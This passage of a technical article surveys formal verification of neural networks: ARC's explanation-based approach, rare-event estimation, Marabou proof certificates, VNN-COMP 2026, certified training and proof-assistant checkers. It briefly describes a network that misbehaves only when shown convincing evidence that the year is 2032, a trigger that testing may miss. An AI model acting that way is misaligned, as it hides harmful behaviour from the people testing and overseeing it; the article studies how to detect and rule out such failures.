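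Researchers don't yet know how to do the conversion into advice. An ARC researcher, writing for himself, says the organization doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand" and that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag". ARC's best guess is that advice should be a kind of compression, perhaps a series of programs that all produce the network's weights, each longer than the last but faster to run.

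The closest attempt uses a network with one very wide hidden layer, where the first set of weights is random and the second is trained. The advice is the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network. ARC believes a program can learn these coefficients alongside gradient descent. The estimator must then sum an infinite series built from them, and in 2025 ARC had only a partial solution for doing this fast enough. Brute force takes too long unless the hidden layer is extremely wide.

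Results for fully trained networks are less encouraging. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes experiments on transformers with one to four layers. The task was to estimate how often a particular token is the network's top output, when that probability is between one in a billion and one in 100,000, using about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the network. The best method that used the network's internals split its final activity into two parts and recombined them across runs, so that n runs gave n² artificial cases. It did better than plain sampling.

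Importance sampling did better still. It chooses inputs that make the rare event more likely, then corrects for that choice. It needs no theory of how the network works. The comparison is not decisive, since the method that analyzed the network's internals used only the last layer. Hilton also argues that importance sampling could fail in the most important cases. For example, if a network misbehaves only when given convincing evidence that the year is 2032, testers may be unable to fake that evidence.

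In the comments on Christiano's post, ARC says it cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. It would consider success on AlgZoo, a collection of very small networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks, a huge milestone. One commenter claims to have computed the exact accuracy of several AlgZoo networks from their weights, including one with 432 parameters, but keeps the code private.

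The plan also requires access to training from the beginning. Matolcsi points out that a developer might only be adapting a base model that it trained years earlier. If nobody recorded the original training in a usable form, the developer might have to train a new model from scratch. Producing the explanation would then require a second training run as well as the explaining program.

Christiano thinks it very likely that trained networks have explanations, but puts the chance that finding them is not much harder than finding the networks at "less than 50-50". His main evidence is that mathematicians working by hand have discovered thousands of surprising facts and also explained them. This is better evidence that explanations exist than that they are about as easy to find as the things they explain. For example, Carl Friedrich Gauss noticed in the 1790s how the primes thin out among larger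 numbers, but mathematicians took another century to prove the pattern.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Matolcsi puts that chance at roughly zero. Christiano also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

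## Certificates found by solvers, and networks trained to be easier to certify

Solvers can certify a trained network from its weights alone, without anyone explaining how the network works. The certificate is the record of the cases the solver has ruled out, so a long search tends to produce a long certificate.

### Branch and bound

The leading solvers for neural networks use a method called branch and bound. ReLU neurons make a network hard to analyze because each one follows one linear rule when its input is positive and another when it is negative. The solver first replaces each neuron with a relaxation, a few linear inequalities that allow everything the neuron can do and also some things it can't. Software for linear problems can then quickly find the highest output the inequalities allow. If this bound is low enough, it proves the claim. If it isn't, the solver picks a neuron, treats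 its positive and negative inputs as separate cases, and computes a new bound for each.

Take a network with one input and two neurons,

f(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 1), for x between −1 and 2,

where relu(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The claim is that f(x) never exceeds 1. It is true, because f stays at 0 until x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1 and then stays there.

Call the first neuron's output p and the second's r, so the network's output is y = p − r. Over this range, the relaxation of the first neuron is

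p ≥ 0, p ≥ x, p ≤ ⅔(x + 1).

The last inequality comes from the straight line between the neuron's outputs, 0 and 2, at the two ends of the range. The second neuron satisfies r ≥ 0 and r ≥ x − 1, and its upper limit makes no difference here. The highest output these inequalities allow is 4/3, at x = 1 with p = 4/3 and r = 0. The first neuron actually outputs 1 at x = 1, but the relaxation allows 4/3, so the bound doesn't prove the claim.

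Splitting the first neuron into two cases proves that y ≤ 1. If the neuron is off, p = 0 and y = −r ≤ 0. If it is on, p = x and y = x − r, and combining this with r ≥ x − 1 gives y ≤ 1. The solver doesn't have to split the second neuron, because r ≥ x − 1 holds whether that neuron is on or off. The certificate consists of the choice of neuron and, for each case, a list of the facts to add together.

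The search depends heavily on which neuron the solver splits first. Suppose the network has a second input w, between −1 and 1, and a third neuron that computes relu(w) but has no effect on the output. If the solver splits this neuron first, the split doesn't constrain x, and the bound is still 4/3 in both halves. The solver then has to split the first neuron in each half, which leaves four cases instead of two.

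A program can remove the extra cases from the certificate. Neither half of the argument depends on the sign of w, so the program can delete the first split and keep just one half. If the solver had split 20 idle neurons first, it would have had to close 2²¹ cases, or about two million, and the pruned certificate would still have two. A real solver would notice a weight of exactly zero, but many neurons in a trained network influence the output without affecting whether the claim holds, and these are harder to recognize in advance.

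### Proof trees in Marabou

For years, neural network solvers could prove that a failure existed by giving an input that caused it, but they offered no proof when they reported that there was none. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added certificates for reports of no failure to Marabou, a solver that splits neurons into cases. Each certificate is a tree in which the branching points record the splits and each leaf contains a short proof that no failure can occur in that case.

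The proof at a leaf is a list of multipliers, one for each equation in the problem. Suppose the solver is looking for an input to the two-neuron network with y of at least 1.1. In the case where the first neuron is on, the equations are

p − r − y = 0,
x − p = 0,
r − x + 1 − s = 0,

where s is a number that can't be negative, so the third equation is another way to write r ≥ x − 1. With the multipliers 1, 1 and 1, the equations add up to 1 − s − y = 0. But y is at least 1.1 and s is at least 0, so the left side is at most −0.1 and can't equal 0. The checker only has to do this addition and look at the limits on each variable.

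Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such multipliers exist for every impossible case. Marabou can record them with little extra work. It solves linear problems with the simplex algorithm, which repeatedly adds multiples of equations to each other, so it only needs to keep track of the multiples it has used.

Isac and colleagues tested certificate production in the solver Marabou on 45 collision-avoidance networks with four properties each. In 113 of the 180 cases, Marabou found that no input violates the property. Producing the certificates increased its running time by 5.7% on average, and checking a certificate took 66.5% less time than solving the problem.

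The 113 certificates had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, and 77 of these failed the check, probably because of rounding errors in the solver. A slower, more exact solver then closed each of the 77 in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's verdicts were right even though 16 of its certificates were wrong. Anyone relying on the certificates alone would have had to reject those 16 true claims.

The figure of 5.7% understates how much producing certificates slows the solver. It comes from comparing two runs of Marabou in which the researchers had turned off techniques that speed up the solver but could not yet produce proofs. The certificates also start from the problem as it stands after Marabou's preprocessing, so a bug in the preprocessing could go unnoticed.

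### When the certificate is as long as the search

A tree that splits n neurons in every possible way has 2ⁿ leaves, but solvers avoid most of them. The collision-avoidance networks have 300 neurons each, yet their certificates averaged about 13,000 leaves, fewer than a full tree over 14 neurons would have. Certificates for other networks aren't guaranteed to be this small, because verification is NP-hard, and solvers often run out of time or memory.

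The checker of a proof tree has to visit every leaf, so the checking cost K grows with the finding cost F. In factoring, by contrast, checking a factor takes one division, however long the search took.

The best-known example is the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem in mathematics, which asks whether the whole numbers from 1 to n can be colored red or blue so that no three numbers of the same color satisfy a² + b² = c². In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used solvers to show that this is possible for n = 7,824 but not for n = 7,825. The certificate for 7,824 is a coloring, which takes one bit per number and fits in 978 bytes. The proof for 7,825 is almost 200 terabytes, about 200 billion times as large.

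Their solvers needed about two days on 800 processor cores, or roughly four core-years. This is far less work than brute force, which would have to try 2⁷⁸²⁵ colorings. But reading the 200-terabyte proof at 500 megabytes per second takes more than four days, even before any logical checking. The mathematicians also published a compressed certificate of 68 gigabytes. A user has to reconstruct the full proof from it before checking, so the compression saves storage but not checking time.

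### Making the proofs smaller

Certificates from Marabou contain lemmas as well as splits and leaves. After each split, the solver works out tighter limits on other neurons. In the two-neuron network, for example, if the second neuron is on, x must be at least 1, so the first neuron must be on too. Some of these deductions rely on how a ReLU behaves as well as on linear equations. Marabou records each of these as a lemma with its own list of multipliers in case a later step needs it, but most turn out to be unnecessary.

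*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that removes unnecessary lemmas while the solver runs. Whenever the solver closes a leaf, the program traces which limits the leaf's proof uses, which lemmas those limits rely on, and so on back to the original problem. When the solver finishes part of the tree, the program deletes every lemma that nothing relied on.

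A further step removes lemmas when a contradiction is stronger than it needs to be. Suppose the equations at a leaf add up to something that must be 0 but is at most −2, and a lemma accounts for 1 of that 2. Without the lemma, the sum is still at most −1, so the contradiction still holds. The program drops as many lemmas as the margin allows, starting with those that contribute least. Another version starts with the lemmas that depend on the most other lemmas, because removing one of those may make many others unnecessary.

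With this last version, proofs were 37% to 82% smaller on average, depending on the benchmark. Checking time fell by 30% to 88%, but on most benchmarks the solver took 7% to 20% longer. The table gives average figures before and after minimization. The solving times also include problems where the solver found a failing input, except for the handwritten digits.

| Task of the network | Neurons | Lists of multipliers | Solving time (seconds) | Checking time (seconds) |
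|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 300 | 302,021 → 53,145 | 266 → 288 | 66 → 8 |
| Control systems | 65 to 198 | 163,592 → 51,493 | 87 → 105 | 14 → 3 |
| Handwritten digits | 1,750 | 49,202 → 11,550 | 1,278 → 1,406 | 1,633 → 365 |
| Wine types | 112 | 55,343 → 34,847 | 61 → 60 | 2.7 → 1.9 |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 → 8,027 | 0.55 → 0.59 | 0.32 → 0.11 |
| Sentences | 128 | 55,067 → 10,063 | 14.7 → 15.9 | 5.9 → 1.0 |

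For the handwritten digits, checking the original proofs took longer than finding them, so a user who distrusted the solver would have spent less time running a second, independent solver of the same speed. Minimizing the proofs makes checking faster than solving, and reduces the total time for one solve and one check from about 2,900 seconds to 1,770.

The simplest version, which removes unused lemmas and ignores the margins, is slightly faster still for a single check, at about 1,720 seconds in total. The version that starts by dropping the smallest contributions takes 320 seconds longer to solve than the simplest one but saves 190 seconds on every check, so its total time is lower from the second check onwards.

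Memory is a more serious limit than time. With 16 gigabytes available, the original method ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 collision-avoidance problems. Removing unused lemmas eliminated all the memory failures and raised the number of problems solved from 123 to 151. The method timed out on the other 29.

The minimized certificates are still much larger than the network. A collision-avoidance network has about 13,000 parameters, and its verification problem has about 600 equations, so each list can contain up to 600 multipliers. An average proof could therefore hold about 180 million numbers before minimization and 32 million afterwards. The minimized proof would then have roughly 2,400 numbers for every network parameter. Many multipliers are zero, so an efficient format would take less space, but probably not thousands of times less.

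The method also removes only lemmas and keeps every split, so it would leave all two million cases in the example with the idle neurons. Deleting unnecessary splits as well might shrink some proofs much further, but the solver would still have to search through all the cases first.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes making the network smaller before the solver starts. In its example, three neurons have outputs that are nearly constant over the inputs in question. Two are always 0, and the third lies between 0.09 and 0.11. Their weights in the output are 1, 1 and −5, so together they add between −0.55 and −0.45. The method replaces all three with an unknown number from that interval.

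The certificate then has two parts: a proof that the smaller network never fails, and a proof that it allows every behavior of the original network. The second part is easy to check because the checker can recompute the intervals layer by layer. The first part should be much shorter than a proof about the original network, since removing each neuron halves the maximum size of the tree.

The computation needed to find a proof may not fall as much. If the smaller network is too crude, the solver finds a failure that the original network doesn't have, and the program has to restore some detail and try again. Once an attempt succeeds, the solver has to run a second time to produce the proof. Elboher and colleagues describe this as work in progress and haven't implemented it, so nobody knows how the computation saved compares with the computation spent on failed attempts.

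### What solvers can handle in 2026

Researchers compare solvers every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. The 2026 edition had 13 solvers and 3,618 problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The time limits add up to 147.5 hours, an average of about two and a half minutes per problem. The table shows part of the range of problems, with average time limits.

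| Benchmark | Parameters | Time limit per problem | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 27 seconds | The state of the drone |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 20 seconds | The encoding of a sentence |
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 2 minutes | The positions and speeds of two aircraft |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | Every pixel of one image, slightly |
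| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | The pixels of one image, slightly |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes | From one pixel value to all 150,528 in one image |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a claim is to certify. If only one pixel value changes, most of VGG-16's neurons may stay on or stay off over that value's whole range, leaving the solver few neurons to split into on and off cases. If pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, brute force can check a claim about a single value in at most 256 runs, without a solver.

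Even tiny transformers are still hard to verify. The designers of the two in the competition deliberately kept them narrow and only two or three layers deep. They also replaced layer normalization, a standard component, with one that is easier to verify. GPT-3 has more than two million times as many parameters as either of them.

More than half of the problems are about small regions around a single image or sentence. For the vision transformers, the claim is that the network's answer stays the same if each of the 3,072 pixel values changes by at most 1/255 of its full range. With whole-number pixel values, each can go down by one, stay the same or go up by one, which gives about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ possible images. A proof covers all of these images, which are far too many to check one by one, but a person could not tell any two of them apart.

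Cordeiro and colleagues explain that claims take this form because nobody has a precise definition of the set developers care about, which is the inputs a network will actually encounter, such as photographs of real roads. Claims usually cover small regions around known examples instead. If each region takes 100 seconds to certify, one machine could take up to 12 days for the regions around 10,000 test images and more than 300 years for those around 100 million training images. A new photograph would still almost certainly lie outside all of them. The collision-avoidance properties are an exception because engineers could describe whole ranges of flight situations directly.

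Most of the competition's results also come without certificates. A solver has to supply the failing input when it reports a failure, but it gets full points for reporting "no failure" unless a competitor produces a valid counterexample. The penalty for a wrong answer is 15 times the reward for a right one, which discourages careless claims but can't expose an error that no other solver contradicts. One entrant, SobolBox, reports "no failure" after an extensive but incomplete search, and its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound".

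Certificates would be particularly useful for vibecheck, the solver that came second, because an AI wrote its code. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

However, proof production so far works only on the smaller benchmarks. Isac and colleagues say they tested minimization on every VNN-COMP benchmark that the proof-producing version of Marabou could reasonably handle. There were four, and they used only some of the problems from one of them.

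Checking a failing input can also be harder than it looks, because programs round differently and an input very close to the boundary may fail in one program and pass in another. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance, so a proof of "no failure" and a counterexample to it could both count as correct. Under the new rules, an input that fails only within the tolerance still earns points but no longer counts as evidence against a proof.

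### Training networks to be easier to certify

If a network is hard to certify, its developer can also change it. A solver needs to split only unstable neurons, which are those whose input is positive at some points in the region and negative at others. In the example above, both neurons are unstable for x between −1 and 2. For x between 0.2 and 0.8, the first neuron is always on and the second is always off, so f(x) is x and the solver has nothing to split.

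In 2018 Kai Xiao and colleagues at MIT proposed training networks to have fewer unstable neurons. A neuron whose input lies between l and u is stable if l and u have the same sign, which makes l·u positive, and unstable if they have opposite signs. The researchers added the term −tanh(1 + l·u) to the training loss, so minimizing the loss favors larger values of l·u and therefore stable neurons. They also pushed many weights to zero, which alone made some infeasible verification problems feasible. The stability term made verification another 4 to 13 times faster.

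Certified training improves a quickly computed bound on the worst score the network could get anywhere in a small region around each example, whereas ordinary training improves the score on the example itself.

The simplest such bound tracks an interval for each neuron. In the two-neuron network with x between −1 and 2, the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is looser than the relaxation's 4/3 because it doesn't account for both neurons having the same input x. For x between 0.2 and 0.8, the intervals give y ≤ 0.8, which is the exact maximum. Training on this bound favors weights for which the crude calculation gives a good bound.

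If the training succeeds, checking takes only about twice as much computation as running the network. To pass an interval through a layer, the checker multiplies the weights by the interval's midpoint and the weights' absolute values by its half-width. The checker needs no certificate beyond the weights, since training has already adjusted them to make the proof work. A user could even check the region around each new photograph as it arrives, instead of guessing in advance which inputs will matter.

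Training a network to be easier to certify can bring the checking time close to the ideal, which is about as long as a few runs of the network. But the developer has to do the work of finding the certificate during training instead, and the network is less accurate.

Training networks to be easier to certify lowers their accuracy considerably. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, ordinary networks are right more than 95% of the time. Alessandro De Palma and colleagues reported in 2024 that one of their certified-training methods produced a network that was about 80% accurate. For about 63% of the test images, they could prove that the network's answer was right and stayed right under any change of up to 2/255 to each pixel value. When they trained a network for changes of up to 8/255, its accuracy fell to about 53%, and they could prove the same for changes of that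 size on only about 35% of images. They still used branch and bound for these proofs, because intervals alone would have certified fewer images.

The vision transformers in VNN-COMP show a similar loss of accuracy. Their designers trained both networks to withstand simulated attacks and added a small interval term to the training of the second. On the same kind of images, the first has an accuracy of 59.78% and the second 62.21%. The interval term may not be why the second does better, since the networks also differ in design and in the strength of the attacks used in training. Their small size probably also accounts for part of the gap between them and ordinary networks.

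The extra training time depends on the method. Computing intervals adds about two passes through the network to each training step. Many recent methods also search for a damaging change to each image, and each search step takes another pass. With eight search steps, one training step takes roughly eleven passes instead of one. This is practical for a small image classifier, but it would multiply the most expensive part of developing a large language model by about eleven, and nobody has a precise claim about language that would justify the extra computation.

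Whether easier certification is worth the loss in performance depends on what the network is for. A developer can easily train a small controller several times, and a guarantee may be worth more than a few percentage points of performance. A company whose image classifier drops from 95% to 80% accuracy would accept errors on another 15% of ordinary images to gain protection against changes that may never occur.

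### Certificates that are networks themselves

For control systems, developers can also train the certificate. The drone controller in VNN-COMP comes with a second function, V, which assigns a number to each state of the drone. V is a Lyapunov function if this number falls at every step until the drone is at rest. It works like the energy of a ball rolling into a bowl, where the ball must end up at the bottom if its energy always decreases.

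The claim that the controller always brings the drone to rest covers unlimited time, so no simulation could prove it. With the certificate V, which assigns a number to each state, a solver only has to show that a single step from any state in a region lowers that number. Gradient descent finds V while it trains the controller, so nobody has to design V by hand. The training also favors controller-certificate pairs that the solver can verify.

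V is a certificate in the full sense, because a poor V can only make the check fail. It is also small and comes from the same process as the network, which is what ARC hopes to achieve for explanations of much larger models. But checking V still requires a solver, because the check must show that something never happens, in this case that no state violates the condition. The benchmark keeps this feasible by using only 275 parameters and six inputs. It also replaces the drone's real physics with a small neural network to simplify the mathematics, so the guarantee applies to the drone only to the extent that this network is accurate.

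### Fine-tuning away the noise

Gross, whose proofs for small transformers lost much of their accuracy to structureless errors, has proposed a gentler change than certified training. Researchers would train a network in the usual way, work out its main mechanism, and then fine-tune the network to shrink the parts of the weights that the mechanism doesn't explain.

If fine-tuning makes the leftovers in every matrix ten times smaller, the worst-case error that a proof has to allow for also shrinks by at least a factor of ten. Without changing the weights, an analyst would need a cleverer argument to get the same improvement.

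If what an explanation leaves out is noise, fine-tuning the network to remove it should reduce accuracy less than certified training does. But some of it could be useful behavior that nobody has understood yet, and removing that would make the network worse at its task. The developer would find this out quickly by testing the new network on a random sample.

The search for a certificate can then adjust both the proof and the network to suit each other. Only someone who controls the weights can do this. An outside inspector has to certify the network as it is, and a certificate for the fine-tuned version is no evidence about the original.

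## Proof assistants as checkers

The program that checks Marabou's certificates is ordinary C++ code, so a bug or rounding error could make it accept a false claim. Researchers can rule out most such errors by writing the checker in a proof assistant, a language for writing both programs and mathematical proofs, and proving the checker correct. A small program called the kernel checks the proof. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are two widely used proof assistants.

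### What the kernel checks

In Lean and Rocq, a statement is a type and a proof is a program of that type. For example, a proof of "A and B" is a pair: a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The kernel checks a proof much as a compiler checks that a program never passes a word to a function that takes a number.

People rarely write these programs in full. They use tactics, which are scripts that search for a proof or fill in routine steps. A bug in a tactic can't make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. In his doctoral thesis, *Performance Engineering of Proof-Based Software Systems at Scale* (2021), Gross traces this design to N. G. de Bruijn, who held that proof checkers should be as small and simple as possible. Rocq also comes with a separate program that rechecks saved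 proofs. Researchers have written another checker for Rocq's proofs in Rocq itself and proved it correct.

The kernel doesn't check whether a theorem means what its author intended. In Lean, dividing one natural number by another rounds down, so 95/100 is 0. Suppose someone uses natural numbers throughout to state that "the number of correct answers divided by the number of inputs is at least 95/100". The claim is then that a natural number is at least 0, and the kernel will accept a short proof of it for any network.

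People therefore have to read the statement and every definition it relies on, including those of the network, the input set and accuracy. The formats that solvers use make this difficult. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, a robustness claim that takes one line of mathematics can take a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB, the usual format for claims. The user also has to negate the claim by hand, because solvers search for inputs that violate it. ONNX, the usual format for networks, describes convolution, a basic operation in image classifiers, in a single sentence without a mathematical definition. Newer languages such as Vehicle let users state claims concisely and translate them for the solver, so people have less to read but have to trust the translator.

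### Three ways to check a large certificate

The cubic proof for networks that pick the largest of four numbers takes about 34 million operations to check. A proof assistant can handle a computation of this size in three ways, which differ in speed and in how much code people have to trust.

One way to check a computation in a proof assistant is to expand it into a proof with a step for every operation. Gross gives the example of proving that 2,000 is even from two rules: 0 is even, and if x is even, so is x + 2. Applying the rules one at a time takes 1,000 steps and 1.8 seconds. The proof contains every even number up to 2,000, and Rocq's basic natural numbers are in unary, so the size of the proof grows at least with the square of the number.

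Another way, called proof by reflection, is to prove a checker correct once and run it inside the kernel. For even numbers, the checker is a function that keeps subtracting 2 and returns "true" if it reaches 0. Gross proves that whenever it returns "true", the number is even. To prove that 2,000 is even, he then needs only this theorem and one run of the function by the kernel. This takes 0.004 seconds, while the step-by-step proof takes 450 times as long. For neural networks, the theorem would be that, for every network, claim and certificate, the claim is true if the checker accepts.

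The fastest way to run a verified checker is to translate it into an ordinary programming language, compile it and run it outside the proof assistant. Gross, Erbsen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Scalable Proof Engine*, did this with a verified program for simplifying expressions and found that it ran about ten times faster than in Rocq's kernel. The kernel doesn't check the result, so the user has to trust the translator, the compiler and any arithmetic libraries. A verified compiler, such as the C compiler CompCert, which was proved correct in Rocq, can reduce how much the user has to trust.

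The table shows how long 34 million steps would take if each took as long as a step in the example with even numbers.

| Method | Code to trust | Time for 34 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of every step | The kernel | 17 hours |
| Verified checker run in the kernel | The kernel, including its fast evaluator | 2 minutes |
| Verified checker run as compiled code | The kernel, translator, compiler and libraries | 13 seconds |

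These times are underestimates, because multiplying fractions takes longer than subtracting 2. The 17-hour estimate also depends on the time growing in proportion to the number of steps. If it grew with the square of that number, as the size of the evenness proof does, the step-by-step proof would take 64 years.

When a certificate is as large as the model, a step-by-step proof is practical only for tiny networks. Running a verified checker in the kernel removes most of the delay and adds little to the trusted code. Compiling the checker may be worthwhile when many people have to check many certificates.

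### Four thousand millennia

Checking time can grow much faster than the size of the problem. Gross told Filan that it may grow exponentially with the number of lines in the program being verified, and that one proof in his thesis would have taken over 4 million years.

That proof belonged to Fiat Cryptography, a project that generates code for arithmetic on very large numbers and proves the code correct. Web browsers use the code for encryption. A computer stores each large number in several machine words, and the time to generate and check the code depended on how many:

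| Machine words | Time |
|---|---|
| 2 | 14 seconds |
| 4 | just under a minute |
| 8 | about 20 hours |
| 17 | over 4,000 millennia (extrapolated) |

Gross extrapolated the last figure from about a hundred smaller examples. On the curve he fitted, each additional word multiplies the time by about 11. The programs had three lines of code per word, so the longest would have had only 51 lines.

Generating the code took very little of this time, 14 seconds out of about 211 hours in the largest example he ran. Rocq spent the rest confirming that the generated code was the same as the verified generator's output. Rocq compares two expressions by replacing names with their definitions, a few at a time, until the two match. It does this instead of computing both results to avoid unnecessary work, such as calculating the factorial of 1,000 to confirm that it equals itself.

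Rocq was replacing the names in the wrong order. The generated code named its intermediate results, and replacing a name too early copies its definition into every place that uses it. If x₁ = x₀ × x₀, x₂ = x₁ × x₁, and so on up to x₂₄, the definitions take 24 short lines, but x₂₄ written out in full contains 2²⁴ copies of x₀, or nearly 17 million. Gross fixed the problem with a 21-character command that told Rocq when to expand the definition behind these names. The time still grew exponentially, but slowly enough for the project's needs.

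Finding those 21 characters required detailed knowledge of how Rocq compares expressions and a tool for measuring how long each part of a proof takes, which Rocq lacked when Gross started his doctorate. Gross and Erbsen argue in *10 Years of Superlinear Slowness in Coq* that this is typical. In their experience, a proof is almost always slow because of a part of the system that has nothing to do with the theorem. They add that Rocq can't always check a proof in time proportional to its length, although this should be possible in theory.

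Fiat Cryptography had a similar problem with rewriting, which means replacing part of an expression with something equal to it. The 17-word example would have taken about 1,000 times the age of the universe with Rocq's fastest built-in rewriting tactic. Lean handled one word in a little under a minute but hadn't finished two words after four hours. The researchers wrote their own rewriting program and proved it correct, so that Rocq could run it instead of building a proof for every replacement. The program handled even the largest numbers in common use for this kind of encryption in less than four minutes.

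The delays therefore came from how the proof assistants worked, and better engineering removed many of them. Gross told Filan he thinks at most two performance engineers have worked on Rocq in its roughly 40 years, so more improvement seems likely. But anyone who estimates the checking cost K by counting arithmetic operations should test the estimate on networks of several sizes before relying on it.

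*Towards a Scalable Proof Engine* also estimates how many lines of proof a large language model would need. Verified software usually needs 10 to 100 lines of proof for each line of code, and the largest projects have a little over a million lines of proof. The paper extrapolates, "wildly" by its own account, to 10¹² to 10¹³ lines for a language model. This estimate treats each parameter roughly like a line of code that needs its own proof. A checker that works for every network of a given design would need no extra lines of proof for a larger network, only more data and a longer run. The estimate is a good reason to write such a checker, but it doesn't show that a suitable certificate exists.

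### Exact numbers and rounded ones

Most proofs about networks ignore rounding, but rounding can change an answer. The standard 32-bit floating-point format can store every whole number up to 16,777,216 but not 16,777,217, which the computer rounds to 16,777,216.

Suppose a network answers "yes" if the sum of 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216 is positive. The exact sum is 1. If a computer adds the numbers from left to right in 32-bit floating point, rounding removes the 1 in the first addition and the result is 0. If it adds the two large numbers first, the result is 1. The same network therefore answers "no" on one machine and "yes" on the other, and a correct proof about the exact sum matches only the second answer.

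Terms this extreme are unusual, but someone may look for inputs where rounding matters. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 paper in which Jia and Rinard exploited numerical errors to refute claims that networks were robust.

A proof can allow for rounding by requiring a margin. Rounding changes the result of a single 32-bit addition by at most one part in 2²⁴, barring extremely large or small values. The error in a sum of three terms, added in any order, is therefore at most about 2/2²⁴ of the sum of their absolute values. In the example this comes to about 4. The exact sum is 1, so a proof that requires this margin correctly fails. For 32 terms of ordinary size, the margin is less than 0.0002% of the sum of their absolute values.

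These error allowances are small for one layer, but they compound over many layers, as errors without structure do. The proof also requires a bound on the error of every other operation, including the exponentials in a transformer's attention, and that bound depends on the software library.

### A more precise checker for Marabou

*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2023) describes a rewrite of Marabou's checker in Imandra, a programming language with its own theorem prover. The new checker stores numbers as exact fractions, which removes rounding errors from the checker but not from the network. The researchers translate the checker into OCaml and compile it.

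The exact checker was about 150 times slower than the C++ checker, but it took less than 40 minutes on each of the collision-avoidance proofs tested. Proof minimization cut the C++ checker's average time on such proofs from 66 seconds to 8. If the exact checker were 150 times slower both before and after minimization, its average time would fall from about 2 hours and 45 minutes to 20 minutes.

The checker by Desmartin and colleagues runs faster if it stores vectors in search trees that leave out the zeros, but they worked on verifying the version with plain lists because lists are easier to reason about in proofs. Users can also save time by skipping the checks on Marabou's lemmas, but then they have to trust that those lemmas are correct.

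As of 2023, the researchers had proved some linear algebra facts that they needed, but not yet that the checker rejects every false certificate. Even a complete proof of the checker's correctness would not cover the step that turns the network into equations before the checker starts.

### A verified certifier and the bugs it avoids

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) presents a completed correctness proof for a much simpler check, which is whether the network's answer stays the same when the input moves by at most ε. For each pair of possible answers, the certifier uses a number L that limits how fast the difference between their scores can change as the input moves.

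Suppose the best answer scores 5, the runner-up scores 3, and L, the most their difference can change per unit of input movement, is 10. If the input moves by at most 0.1, the difference can change by at most 1, so the best answer stays ahead. If the input can move by 0.3, the difference could change by 3, which is more than the lead of 2, so the certifier rejects the claim that the answer will stay the same. The certifier makes this comparison for every other possible answer, using only the scores and the stored values of L.

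To find L, the certifier computes a limit on how much each layer before the last can stretch the distance between two inputs. It multiplies these limits together, then multiplies the result by a limit for the last layer. ReLU neurons never increase the distance, so they don't increase L. Finding L takes some computation, but the certifier does it only once per network. L can be much larger than necessary because the calculation assumes that every layer stretches the same difference as much as possible. The method therefore works best on networks whose developers kept L small during training.

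The idea comes from Leino and colleagues, whose own certifier had several flaws. Tobler and colleagues demonstrated one of them on an ordinary network that recognizes handwritten digits with 98.45% accuracy. They repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last, which hardly changes the true value of L. After enough repetitions, the certifier computed a value that was far too small. It then certified that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were classified correctly and would remain so under any change of up to 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found changes within that limit that altered the answer for 8,682 of those images.

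A second bug made the program certify any answer whose scores were all equal, at any distance. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that produces such scores. A third flaw was a rounding error that made the program compute L as 0 for networks with very small weights. The method for estimating L was also unsound, because it could return a number below the true limit. A mathematical proof of the basic idea would not have exposed the two bugs, which were in the code.

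Tobler and colleagues wrote their version in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks that code meets its specification, and used exact fractions throughout. This rules out all these flaws, but users still have to trust Dafny's verifier and compiler. Dafny has no small kernel like those of Lean and Rocq, and relies on an automatic solver for most of its reasoning.

The theorem also assumes that the scores are the network's exact output for the given input. A network that runs in rounded arithmetic produces slightly different scores, so a user would need an extra margin to cover the difference. Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that some floating-point problems remain.

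### Defining the network once

TorchLean, a framework for building and verifying networks in Lean, deals more directly with whether the network in the proof matches the network that runs. George and colleagues describe how the copy that a solver reads can differ from the network that developers wrote in PyTorch, a programming library. For example, an exporter that records a single run misses any branch that run didn't take. If the copy handles the edges of an image differently from the original, the certificate may be valid only for the copy.

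With TorchLean, a developer defines the network once in Lean, and the software turns the definition into a graph of basic operations. Lean can interpret this graph using exact real numbers for proofs, 32-bit numbers for running the network, or intervals for computing bounds. Other solvers can find certificates, which Lean then checks against the same graph. The shape of each table of numbers is part of its type, so Lean rejects a network whose layers have incompatible shapes.

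TorchLean can run networks on GPUs for speed, but its developers explicitly exclude the GPU routines from what they claim to have verified. A user who runs a network this way has to assume that the routines compute what the graph specifies, including the rounding.

### What formalizing the proofs for small transformers would add

No proof assistant yet checks the proofs for networks that pick the largest number. The argument Q is handwritten and the computation C is PyTorch code, though Gross told Filan that both could go into a proof assistant. PyTorch rounds its numbers, so the bounds it computes could be slightly wrong even if Q is correct.

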